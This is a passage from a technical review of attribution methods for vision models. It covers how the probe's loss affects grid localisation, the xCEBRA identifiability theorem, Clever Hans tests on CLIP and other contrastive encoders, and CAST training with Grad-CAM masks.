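Binary cross-entropy passes each score separately through a sigmoid, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, and penalises the correct class for a low value and every other class for a high one. For an image of class $c$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(s_c)-\sum_{k\neq c}\log\big(1-\sigma(s_k)\big).$$

The binary loss has no shared denominator to cancel a shift, so a shift changes the loss. The two probes in the table have the same softmax cross-entropy, 0.02, but their binary losses are 0.25 and 0.71. The binary loss penalizes the second probe for giving "bus" a score of 0, where a clearly negative score would be better. Training with this loss would therefore move the second probe away from its present weights.

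*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) distinguishes softmax cross-entropy from binary cross-entropy by whether relative or absolute scores matter. Softmax cross-entropy requires only that the correct class score higher than the others on the same image, while binary cross-entropy pushes the scores of correct classes above zero and all others below zero on every image. In the paper's idealised model, which can choose its features freely, and without a penalty on the biases, adding the same constant to every bias turns one best solution for softmax cross-entropy into another, whereas binary cross-entropy has only one best bias value.

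This explains why the freedom exists and why binary cross-entropy removes it, but not how much it harms an ordinary probe. The gradient of softmax cross-entropy for the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k-y_k)h$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_k$ and the $y_k$ each sum to one over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weights, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks it toward zero. A probe that starts with small random weights should end with an average close to zero and no large arbitrary shift.

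This calculation fits the results of Eriksson and colleagues, who subtracted the average map of the other classes from a Grad-CAM map and got a map that looked almost the same as the original. If the weights of 200 bird classes add up to zero, the subtraction makes the map about 0.5% stronger and changes nothing else. Subtracting the average protects against a tampered network, but it is unlikely to improve the maps of a normally trained probe.

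Resemblance between classes better explains why ordinary probes localise poorly. Suppose a photograph of a horse gets a score of 9 for "horse", 5 for "cow" and very low scores for everything else. The softmax loss is only 0.02, because the score for "horse" is well above the others. The score for "cow" is still positive, because a horse looks more like a cow than the average class does. In a grid that contains both animals, the map for "cow" will therefore put positive values on the horse.

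Binary cross-entropy adds a loss of 5.0 for that score alone, and training pushes the score below zero. The horse's cell then makes a negative contribution overall. The grid pointing game ignores negative values, so the localisation score rises.

### Changing the encoder and changing the loss

Gairola and colleagues tested five encoders with LRP. The table gives grid localisation scores (in percent) for probes trained with each loss, and the gain (in percentage points) from switching to binary cross-entropy.

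| Encoder | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 18 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | 32 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 9 | 32 | 23 |

Every encoder localised better with binary cross-entropy than with softmax cross-entropy. With softmax cross-entropy, the supervised network scored below the 11.1% that an evenly spread map would get, so most of its positive attribution fell on the wrong photographs. Gairola and colleagues also tested vision transformers, with attribution methods designed for them, such as CheferLRP, a form of LRP for attention layers. Binary cross-entropy generally improved localisation there too, which suggests that the effect does not depend on convolutional layers.

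For LRP, at least, pretraining matters as much as the probe's loss, and probably more. The five encoders span 43 points with softmax cross-entropy and 60 with binary cross-entropy, and both ranges are larger than any gain from changing the loss. The order of the encoders is also the same with both losses. In their conference slides, Gairola and colleagues conclude instead that training the classification head "matters more than pre-training". The full table does not support this, although the results for the three self-supervised encoders do if the probes use softmax cross-entropy. Those encoders differ by only 4 points, while changing the loss adds between 18 and 40.

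The probe still affects the scores enough to make comparisons misleading when models are explained through different probes. CLIP leads BYOL by 51 to 48 if CLIP is explained through a binary probe and BYOL through a softmax probe, but BYOL leads by 15 points or more when both probes use the same loss. The size of a gap also depends on the loss. MoCo v2 leads BYOL by 2 points with softmax cross-entropy and by 14 with binary cross-entropy.

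Such mismatches arise easily, because a supervised network comes with its own classifier while a self-supervised encoder needs a new one. Training the same kind of probe on both frozen encoders removes that difference. Reporting results for both losses also shows whether the ranking depends on the loss. Zhao and colleagues' maps suggested that contrastive models use backgrounds more than a supervised network does, but they computed the maps through linear classifiers, so a mismatch may have affected the result.

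### Probes with more than one layer

A linear probe can only add up weighted features. Suppose an encoder has one feature for stripes and one for a horse-like shape. A linear probe for "zebra" gives both a positive weight, so a tiger's stripes appear as evidence for "zebra" even when the bias keeps the total score negative. A probe with a hidden layer can include a unit such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{stripes}+\text{shape}-1)$. If each feature is either 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 for a zebra but 0 for a tiger, so the tiger's stripes get no attribution through it.

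Gairola and colleagues found that probes with hidden layers draw class-specific features out of frozen encoders better than linear probes do. They tested both conventional layers and B-cos layers, which make a network easier to explain. With the weight vector $w$ scaled to length one, a B-cos unit outputs

$$(w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}.$$

The second factor weakens the response when the input $x$ is poorly aligned with the weights, so the unit responds strongly only when its weights line up with patterns in its input. At $B=2$, an input with a cosine of 0.5 produces half of its ordinary weighted sum. For any given input, the layer also acts as a plain matrix multiplication, so its output can be divided exactly into contributions from each component of the input.

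Three-layer B-cos probes improved class-specific localisation. Hesse and colleagues' patch deletion test gives separate evidence for this design, as a ResNet-50 built entirely from B-cos layers had considerably more accurate maps than a standard ResNet-50 with any of the usual attribution methods. However, that whole network was trained with labels, while a B-cos probe makes only the last few layers easier to explain and leaves the frozen encoder unchanged.

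### Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM

Binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve Input×Gradient or Grad-CAM on conventional networks. This exception matters because many studies of contrastive models use one of these two methods.

Input×Gradient probably scores about the same with either probe because its maps of deep networks are noisy. Suppose the horse's cell has positive values that add up to 50 and negative values that add up to −45, for a total of 5. A binary probe might change these to 47 and −48. The total is now negative, as the loss requires, but the grid pointing game counts only the positive values, and those have hardly changed. If all nine cells look like this, the score stays near 11% with either probe. LRP's rules can suppress much of this noise, so its positive values follow the total more closely.

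Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so noise does not explain its result. Rao and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing the score back to the pixels. Its maps may therefore be fairly well localised with either loss, which leaves less room for improvement.

Supervised classifiers show the same inconsistency. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) copied each network's classification head, trained the copy with a balanced form of binary cross-entropy and drew Grad-CAM maps through it. They then measured how often a box drawn from the map matched the annotated object on ImageNet. The match rate rose from 49.02% to 59.43% for VGG-16, but fell from 55.28% to 53.61% for ResNet-50 and from 46.35% to 45.18% for InceptionV3. InceptionV3 had the lowest starting score, so limited room for improvement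 can't fully explain the declines.

Oh and Noh also set negative channel weights to zero in the maps from the new head, so part of any change may come from this clipping instead of the loss. Even so, switching the loss does not reliably improve Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet, and anyone who tries it should check the result on grids first.

### Better localised or more faithful

Binary cross-entropy may improve localisation because the maps become more faithful, or because the new probe relies on different features. Scores on the grid pointing game cannot show which explanation is right. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The classifier recognises each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, one dog's features also raise the score for the other breed. A map that marks both dogs gets a low localisation score even though it correctly shows what raises the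 class score.

Gairola and colleagues also ran pixel-deletion tests, with mixed results. Hesse and colleagues warn that such tests are poorly suited to comparing different models, because a model's confidence affects the deletion curve. This concern applies to probes trained with different losses, which are different models even when they share an encoder.

Whether we use scores or probabilities also affects the result of a deletion test. If we delete the meadow from the earlier photograph, the pooled features become (2, 0). The second probe's score for "cow" falls from 4 to 0, which is consistent with its map, but its probability for "cow" stays at 0.98. If we delete the cow instead, the score stays at 4 and the probability drops to 0.5. The map that marks the meadow is therefore faithful to the score but doesn't explain the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend judging deletion tests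 by probabilities or accuracy for this reason.

A stricter grid test, Rao and colleagues' DiFull setting, would help to separate errors in the map from changes in the probe. The network processes each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own classification head, so the other photographs cannot influence the score. Any attribution outside the correct cell is then an error of the attribution method. If binary cross-entropy greatly improved localisation on ordinary grids but not in DiFull, the gain would come mainly from a change in what raises the probe's class score.

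The role of the common shift could be tested by subtracting the softmax probe's average weight vector from each class's weights and adding the binary probe's average instead. This adds the same vector to every class, so the predictions would not change. If localisation rose to the level of the binary probe, the whole gain would come from moving the zero point of the scores, and it would not require the two probes to use different evidence to tell classes apart. Any remaining gap would suggest that the differences between class weights also matter, and therefore that the two probes use the encoder's features differently.

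## Tests on data whose true causes are known

Researchers can check an attribution map against known causes in simulated data, because the person who writes the simulation decides which hidden cause drives which signal. Photographs come with no record of which pixels a model ought to use, so researchers usually test maps of them by deleting pixels, but the results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

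Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*. They work with signals that change over time, such as the activity of neurons in a moving animal. Their method, xCEBRA, trains an encoder contrastively with a penalty on its gradients, then inverts those gradients to make a map. They prove that, under certain conditions, the map correctly shows which signals depend on which hidden factors.

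### The simulation and its true map

The generative model starts with hidden factors $c_1,\dots,c_G$, such as a rat's position and its running speed. A factor can have several coordinates. Each factor changes over time independently of the others:

$$p\big(c^{(t)}\mid c^{(t-1)}\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{G}p\big(c_i^{(t)}\mid c_i^{(t-1)}\big),\qquad p\big(c_i^{(t)}\mid c_i^{(t-1)}\big)\propto e^{-\delta(c_i^{(t)},\,c_i^{(t-1)})}.$$

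Here $\delta$ is small when two values are similar, so small changes are more likely than large ones. A mixing function $g$ turns the factors into the recorded signals, $x=g(c)$. Different factor values must produce different signals, since otherwise no encoder could tell them apart. Each signal depends on only some of the factors.

The true map comes from the Jacobian of $g$, the table of derivatives $\partial x_i/\partial c_j$, with a row for each signal and a column for each factor coordinate. A zero entry means that the signal does not depend on the factor. Only the positions of the zeros count, so a map can be correct by this definition and still rank the strongest connection below the weakest.

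An attribution method is identifiable if it produces the same pattern of zeros for every encoder that fits the data equally well. The encoders that Schneider and colleagues consider differ only by a matrix $B$ that can mix coordinates within a factor but not between factors. For example, $B$ can rotate the rat's two position coordinates but cannot blend position with speed.

### An encoder that mixes two factors

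Contrastive training does not normally prevent a single encoder output from blending several hidden factors. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that, under idealised conditions, an encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss recovers the factors only up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space.

Suppose a rat runs along a track, with position $a$ and speed $b$ as the two factors. Neuron 1 responds to position ($x_1=a$), neuron 2 to both ($x_2=a+b$) and neuron 3 to speed ($x_3=b$). One encoder outputs $a$ and $b$. A second outputs $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, which is the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The distance between the outputs at any two moments is the same for both encoders, so a contrastive loss based on distance is also the same. The table shows how much each neuron changes with each factor, and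 with each output of the rotated encoder.

| | Position | Speed | Rotated output 1 | Rotated output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If a researcher mistook the two rotated outputs for position and speed, the map would be wrong for every neuron. Neurons 1 and 3 would appear to respond to both factors, and neuron 2, the only one that responds to both, would appear to respond to just one.

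Schneider and colleagues prevent this by dividing the encoder's output into groups, one for each factor, and using recorded behaviour to choose the positive pairs. For the position group, a positive pair can be two moments at which the rat was in nearly the same place, whatever its speed. Speed doesn't help recognise such a pair, so the best position output doesn't contain speed.

Zimmermann and colleagues found another way to remove the rotation. For certain distributions of positive pairs, in which the coordinate axes differ from other directions, a loss matched to the distribution recovers each factor separately, up to order and sign.

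### What the Jacobian penalty adds

Even an encoder that separates the factors perfectly can give a wrong map. In the example, $x_2-x_1-x_3$ is always zero, so the encoder can add any multiple of it to its position output without changing that output. For any number $t$,

$$a=(1-t)\,x_1+t\,x_2-t\,x_3.$$

With $t=0$, the encoder computes position from neuron 1 alone. With $t=1$, it subtracts neuron 3 from neuron 2 and does not use neuron 1. Both encoders produce identical embeddings for every recorded moment, so the contrastive loss is the same for both, but their gradients are completely different.

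The penalty settles the choice. It adds to the contrastive loss the average squared size of the encoder's Jacobian,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For the position output this sum is $(1-t)^2+2t^2$, which is smallest at $t=1/3$. The encoder then spreads its weight over all three neurons.

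Its gradient still differs from the true map because it gives neuron 3 a value of −1/3 for position. The last step of xCEBRA, called Inverted Neuron Gradient, therefore takes the pseudo-inverse $J_f^+$ of the encoder's Jacobian. The encoder maps signals to factors, so inverting its Jacobian gives an estimate of how signals change with factors. The next table compares the values for position. The encoder without the penalty uses $t=1$ for position and computes speed from neuron 3.

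| Values for position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, no penalty | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Inverted gradient, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, with penalty | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Inverted gradient, with penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the penalty and the inversion together recover the true map. Without the penalty, the inverted map misses neuron 1 altogether.

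The penalty does not prevent the rotation in the previous example, because rotating the outputs leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The method needs the separate groups to prevent it. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) reviews other methods that constrain a Jacobian, for example by maximising its volume or making its columns orthogonal. Those methods aim to recover the hidden factors, whereas xCEBRA uses its penalty to choose between encoders that may already have recovered them.

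### The theorem

The theorem generalises this calculation. It assumes that the data follow the generative model above and that a differentiable encoder minimises the penalised contrastive loss in the limit of unlimited data. The encoder must also be flexible enough to match the distribution of positive pairs, and the penalty must be weak enough that it only determines which of the best contrastive solutions the encoder reaches. Under these conditions, the pseudo-inverse of the encoder's Jacobian has zeros in the same places as the true map.

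The argument has three steps:

1. Contrastive training with separate groups recovers the factors up to the matrix $B$, so $f(g(c))=Bc$, apart from a possible constant. By the chain rule, $J_fJ_g=B$.
2. If there are more signals than factor coordinates, many Jacobians $J_f$ satisfy this equation. The penalty selects the smallest, which is $J_f=BJ_g^+$.
3. The pseudo-inverse of that Jacobian is $J_f^+=J_gB^{-1}$. Since $B^{-1}$ mixes coordinates only within a factor, a signal that does not depend on a factor gets zeros for all of that factor's coordinates, and a signal that does depend on it gets at least one nonzero value.

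The guarantee therefore applies to whole factors. If a neuron responds to the rat's north–south position but not to its east–west position, the map correctly connects the neuron to position but may give both coordinates nonzero values.

### Results on simulated signals and neurons

Schneider and colleagues tested xCEBRA on several synthetic datasets to check how well each method separated the zero entries of the true map from the nonzero ones. The baselines included Shapley values, other gradient-based methods, and feature ablation, which removes inputs and measures the change in the output. xCEBRA recovered the pattern of zeros robustly and did significantly better than these methods, and it could also outperform supervised baselines.

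A network trained on labels can do worse than a contrastive one. Training a network to predict the rat's position also leaves $t$ undetermined, because every value of $t$ predicts position perfectly, and it doesn't require the network to represent speed. Even with the penalty, inverting the gradient of a position output alone gives 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for the three neurons, so neuron 3 still appears to respond to position. The inversion can separate position from speed only if the embedding contains both. Contrastive training has an advantage here because it can also learn unlabelled factors, using moments close together in time as positives.

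These tests are stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because a wrong map gets a low score even if it looks sensible. But the data come from a simulation built to resemble the theorem's assumptions. The tests therefore show that the method works when those assumptions hold at least roughly, and are weaker evidence of how it performs on data that break them.

The application to neuroscience uses simulated cells and recordings of grid cells from rats. A grid cell fires whenever the animal crosses one of many regularly spaced places, so the recorded position can serve as the behavioural variable. The $R^2$ scores for the rat recordings measure how accurately position can be decoded from the embedding, where 1 is perfect, not how accurate the map is. In the three-neuron example, every value of $t$ allows perfect decoding, but most values give a wrong map. The true map for real neurons is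 also unknown, so researchers can only compare the result with other evidence about which cells encode position.

Grid cells also complicate the definition of the true map, which requires the Jacobian to have zeros in the same places for every value of the factors. At the peak of a firing field, a small step in any direction barely changes the cell's activity, so the derivative there is zero even though the cell depends strongly on position. A map of the whole recording therefore has to combine Jacobians from many moments. Real neurons also fire irregularly, while the generative model has no noise.

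### The true map is not a map of what the encoder uses

The ground truth in these tests describes the data, so matching it is different from faithfulness as defined earlier. The encoder with the penalty uses neuron 3 to calculate position, subtracting a third of that neuron's activity to cancel the effect of speed on neuron 2. Setting neuron 3 to zero changes the position output, so a deletion test would correctly count the neuron as important. The inverted map is also correct to give neuron 3 an attribution of zero, because the rat's position has no effect on that neuron.

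The same thing can happen with photographs. An encoder might use the brightness of the sky to correct its estimate of a cow's colour. The cow's colour doesn't affect the sky's pixels, so a map of the pixels it affects would not highlight the sky, but a map of the pixels the encoder uses would. A neuroscientist who wants to know which cells encode position needs the inverted map, but to find out whether a model relies on backgrounds, someone would need the ordinary gradient or a test that changes the background.

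### Why the theorem does not cover SimCLR or MoCo

The theorem requires an encoder that has recovered the hidden factors, and ordinary contrastive training on images is not known to produce one. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such theories describe simplified versions of SimCLR, not the versions used in practice. The theories usually assume unlimited data and complete convergence, and their model of positive pairs doesn't fit heavy cropping.

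Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this mismatch in *InfoNCE*. They used Causal 3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images with seven object classes and ten known factors. They made positive pairs either by augmenting images or by changing the factors and rendering the scene again. They also tested AnInfoNCE, their version of the loss, which learns how much each factor varies between positives. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear or nonlinear model predicts from the embedding.

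| Positive pairs | Loss | Class accuracy | Linear $R^2$ | Nonlinear $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentations | InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Augmentations | AnInfoNCE | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Changed factors | InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Changed factors | AnInfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

With augmentations, the InfoNCE encoder classified the objects perfectly but lost about half of the information about the factors. High accuracy therefore does not show that an encoder meets the theorem's conditions. A map can still be correct when the linear $R^2$ is low, because an encoder can transform each factor nonlinearly without mixing it with the others. Missing factors are a more serious problem, as the position-only network showed.

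Rusak and colleagues could not repeat this measurement on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because the true factors behind those photographs are unknown. Instead, they tested how well the features could be used to predict which augmentations had been applied. On CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE raised the average accuracy of these predictions from 57.7% to 80.5%, where chance is 50%, but lowered classification accuracy from 90.9% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, classification accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. Training that brings an encoder closer to the theorem's conditions may therefore make it less useful for classification.

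More data would not necessarily help. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that if positive pairs always share some factors, an encoder that distorts the hidden space can get a lower contrastive loss than one that preserves it. Suppose two crops of a photograph always show the same species but differ in lighting. An encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the part of the embedding that represents lighting, because this makes the crops' embeddings more similar.

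In simulations with three hidden coordinates, the linear $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for all five mixing functions when every coordinate varied between positives. When one coordinate was held fixed, the $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.13 for three of the functions, and to 0.25 and 0.72 for the other two. Encoders designed to invert the particular mixing function raised the $R^2$ to at least 0.88 for the four functions where such a design existed. Nobody knows the mixing function of natural photographs, so such encoders can't be designed for them, although convolutional networks may provide a weak form of this remedy.

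Zimmermann and colleagues reported more optimistic results, with recovery still working even when their assumptions were severely violated. The results need not conflict, because assumptions can be violated in different ways. Using the wrong shape for the distribution of positives may do little harm, while holding a factor fixed removes the information needed to recover it.

As Rusak and colleagues note, the theory applies to the projection head's output, so a guarantee would not cover the encoder features that users of SimCLR and MoCo keep.

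### From neurons to pixels

Even if a contrastive image model met every condition, its heatmaps for individual photographs would not be guaranteed to be correct. Each signal in a neural recording always comes from the same neuron, so we can ask whether that neuron depends on position. But a given pixel may show a cow in one photograph and grass in the next. If cows can appear anywhere, every pixel depends on the cow in some image, so a single map of connections for all the images marks the whole frame.

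The result therefore concerns how signals depend on factors in general, while a heatmap is usually used to explain a single image. The Jacobian can still be computed for one image, but its zeros then change from image to image, whereas the true map is defined to have the same zeros for every image.

The lesson about redundant inputs does apply to natural photographs, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. Many encoders could produce nearly the same embeddings for these photographs but have very different gradients, so their gradient maps may disagree. A Jacobian penalty could reduce this arbitrariness in SimCLR or MoCo, though it would not guarantee that the resulting map is correct.

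Rendered images could be used to test whether the benefit of the penalty extends to pixels. A researcher could change one factor slightly, such as the colour of an object, render the scene again and record which pixels change. This gives a true map for that image, which the researcher could compare with the inverted gradients of encoders trained with and without the penalty.

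## Predictions checked by altered images and retraining

Ordinary photographs have no known correct map to check a heatmap against, but a heatmap can still suggest a prediction to test. If a heatmap suggests that a network recognises garbage trucks by a printed logo, adding the logo to photographs of other trucks should make the network mistake them for garbage trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on contrastive models. Other researchers have used heatmaps or object masks to retrain a model and measured whether it improved. An improvement is weaker evidence about the original model, because a mask can help training without showing what that model used.

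### Suspicions from BiLRP

Kauffmann and colleagues were looking for Clever Hans effects, in which a model reaches a correct output through an irrelevant feature. The name comes from a horse that seemed able to do sums but was reacting to other signals (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). A test set rarely exposes such an effect if it contains the same irrelevant feature as the training data.

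The analysis used BiLRP to find the pairs of regions that made two images similar. It covered four networks with ResNet-50 encoders: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. Because BiLRP relies on propagation rules instead of plain gradients, its successes are not direct evidence for Grad-CAM or Input×Gradient maps.

The study appeared as a preprint in 2024. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published it. In the preprint, the researchers examine three suspicions, about X-rays, fish and trucks, but they alter images only for the one about trucks.

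### X-rays from two sources

For pairs of X-rays from COVID patients, BiLRP connected text-like annotations on the two images. Kauffmann and colleagues had combined two X-ray collections to imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic. A collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that predates COVID supplied 2,597 negative images, and one hosted on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images.

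A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's frozen features reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. It classified all 45 NIH negatives in the test set correctly but misclassified 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives as COVID cases. That is a 40% false-positive rate, although with only 25 images the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

A rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would be right on 94% of the training images. The classifier could therefore use anything that distinguishes the collections, including the X-ray machine, the exposure or the patient's position. LRP heatmaps suggest that it uses printed marks, since evidence against COVID often fell on annotations in the upper right corner. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to the GitHub negatives having different annotations from the NIH ones.

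However, they did not add or erase text on any X-ray. They also did not report the same test for another encoder, which might have made the same mistakes with these training data. The false positives are good evidence that the classifier relied on the source of an image, but they don't show that the printed text was responsible. Erasing the text and classifying the same 25 images again would test that directly.

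### Fish and the people holding them

The other two suspicions came from ImageNet photographs. For some kinds of fish, BiLRP showed that SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched photographs by the bodies of the people in them, while CLIP matched them by the people's faces. For garbage trucks, CLIP matched photographs by a logo printed in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks.

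Kauffmann and colleagues trained two probes on each network, one to tell apart 16 kinds of fish and the other 8 kinds of truck. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent on the original test photographs and on altered or selected ones.

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
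| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

People appear more often with some fish than others, since anglers pose with coho salmon but not with lionfish, so a probe can use a person as a clue to the species. To remove this clue, the researchers kept only photographs in which an object detector found a person, and reweighted them so that each kind of fish counted for at most ten photographs.

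Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on these photographs and SimCLR lost 3.6, while the supervised network lost 2.0. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that relying on people harmed the two self-supervised networks. The last column of the table weakens this conclusion for SimCLR, which lost 3.8 points on photographs without people, about as much as on those with people. The supervised network lost 4.3 points on the photographs without people. Losing the clue could lower accuracy in both groups, but the supervised network also lost accuracy, even though its heatmaps focused on the fish. Some of these drops probably come from the mix of species in each group, or from how hard its photographs are to classify.

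On photographs with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were wrong assignments to one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. A network that uses the presence of a person as a sign of those species would tend to make such errors. The evidence that Barlow Twins does this is fairly strong, because it also did much worse on photographs with people than on those without.

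Selecting photographs is still a weaker test than altering them. A fish in someone's hands is usually out of the water, and often smaller in the frame and seen from the side. Any of these differences could affect the result. Replacing the person with more of the background, while leaving the fish unchanged, would separate the person's effect from the effects of these differences.

### A logo on every truck

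Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo like the one on the garbage truck pictures into all 400 test photographs, 50 for each kind of truck. The trucks stayed the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the logo.

CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a loss of 18 photographs, while no other network lost more than 0.6 points. The BiLRP results had suggested both outcomes, because only CLIP had matched trucks by the logo. CLIP also made the kind of mistake expected, falsely identifying a garbage truck in 43 of the 78 altered photographs it got wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly over all possible confusions, there would be about 10 such errors. They made up less than 15% of the other networks' mistakes.

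The supplement's text gives accuracies for the unaltered trucks about two to three points higher than its table does. The text also says that the other networks lost less than one point, which fits only the table's figures.

All the probes learned from the same truck photographs, but only CLIP's used the logo, which suggests that the encoder made the difference. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, in which text in a picture often helps match it to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train by matching random crops, and many crops leave out a logo in the corner. Most crops include a person in the middle of the picture, which may explain why these two networks respond to people.

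The researchers argue that such effects come less from the data than from the way unsupervised methods learn. The comparison with the supervised network only partly supports this, because that network had already learned which features to use from ImageNet labels for these same fish and trucks. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes more cautiously that neither larger scale nor self-supervised training inherently solves the problem of spurious correlations.

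The truck test is the best evidence of the three that a similarity map identified something a contrastive model relies on, but it covers only one logo. SimCLR lost almost no accuracy when the logo appeared, so a user who ran only this test might have thought it free of Clever Hans effects, though its fish maps suggest otherwise. CLIP might also rely on other irrelevant features of truck photographs, such as the street, that did not stand out in the pairs the researchers examined. Drops in accuracy after alterations support claims about the altered features but cannot rule out reliance on features that nobody altered.

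### Removing the text features from CLIP

If CLIP detects the logo through a few internal features, removing those features should restore its accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues ranked the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP's encoder by how strongly they respond to text, then removed the highest-ranked ones.

| Feature maps removed | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original trucks (%) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
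| Accuracy, logo added (%) | 80.5 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 81.2 |

Removing one feature map recovered 3.3 of the 4.5 lost points, and removing five recovered all of them without reducing accuracy on the original photographs. With 20 removed, the logo no longer had any effect, but accuracy fell on both sets, probably because the network had also lost features it used to recognise trucks.

The repair strengthens the evidence that the logo lowered accuracy, because it confirms that explanation by changing the network itself. The researchers do not report removing the same number of feature maps at random. Random removal would be unlikely to restore exactly the accuracy lost to the logo, but testing it would show how specific the repair is.

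Unlike repairing the probe, repairing the encoder benefits every classifier later built on it. However, the repaired encoder may respond less well to text, which the truck test doesn't measure. This would be a problem for someone using CLIP to find photographs of shop signs.

A stricter way to check an explanation is to remove the suspected feature from the training data and retrain the model. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) does this with a watermark that happens to correlate with one class. It then measures the retrained model's accuracy on images in which the watermark no longer correlates with that class. For every explanation method, it uses the watermark's exact location in the removal step, so the result depends on whether the method identified the right feature, not on how precisely its heatmap outlined it.

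### Training a network to match a mask

Some researchers use attribution maps during training. In *CASTing Your Model*, Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues (2021) noticed that MoCo sometimes matched two views of a dog by the grass around it. Their method, CAST, penalises MoCo when its Grad-CAM map does not match a mask of the main objects.

The masks come from Deep-USPS, a program that finds conspicuous objects without human outlines. Selvaraju and colleagues call the masks unsupervised, but Mo and colleagues point out that programs of this type start from a network that had already trained with labels. CAST uses each mask twice:

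1. It chooses the two crops of a photograph so that each contains at least 20% of the masked area. This reduces the chance that one crop shows a giraffe and the other only sky.
2. It blacks out everything outside the mask in the second crop, computes the dot product of the two embeddings, and makes a Grad-CAM map of the first crop with that dot product as the target score. The second crop's embedding acts as a constant.

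If $G$ is this map and $M$ the mask of the first crop, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{att}}=1-\frac{G\cdot M}{\lVert G\rVert\,\lVert M\rVert}.$$

Suppose the crop shows a giraffe on the left and savannah on the right, so the mask is (1, 0). A map of (4, 3) gets a penalty of 0.2, and a map of (3, 4) gets 0.4. Doubling every value in a map doesn't change its penalty. CAST adds three times this penalty to the ordinary contrastive loss. Because the map is computed from a gradient, each training update has to differentiate that gradient.

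Selvaraju and colleagues trained all versions on COCO. They tested the encoders on standard tasks and on the Backgrounds Challenge, a set of test images showing objects from nine ImageNet classes on other backgrounds. The middle column shows the version trained with the constrained crops but without the penalty.

| Test | MoCo | With constrained crops | With full CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC classification (mean average precision) | 67.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
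| ImageNet classification (accuracy, %) | 46.5 | 46.0 | 48.7 |
| VOC object detection (average precision) | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| COCO object detection (average precision) | 38.3 | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Backgrounds Challenge, original images (%) | 72.62 | 74.79 | 77.33 |
| Object on a background from a random class (%) | 30.44 | 39.14 | 39.93 |
| Object on black (%) | 30.42 | 33.73 | 43.26 |
| Background only, tiled over the object (%) | 12.62 | 11.88 | 12.59 |
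| Overlap of Grad-CAM map and mask (mean IoU) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

CAST improved results on all the standard tasks. On VOC detection, it beat an encoder trained with ImageNet labels, which scored 53.5.

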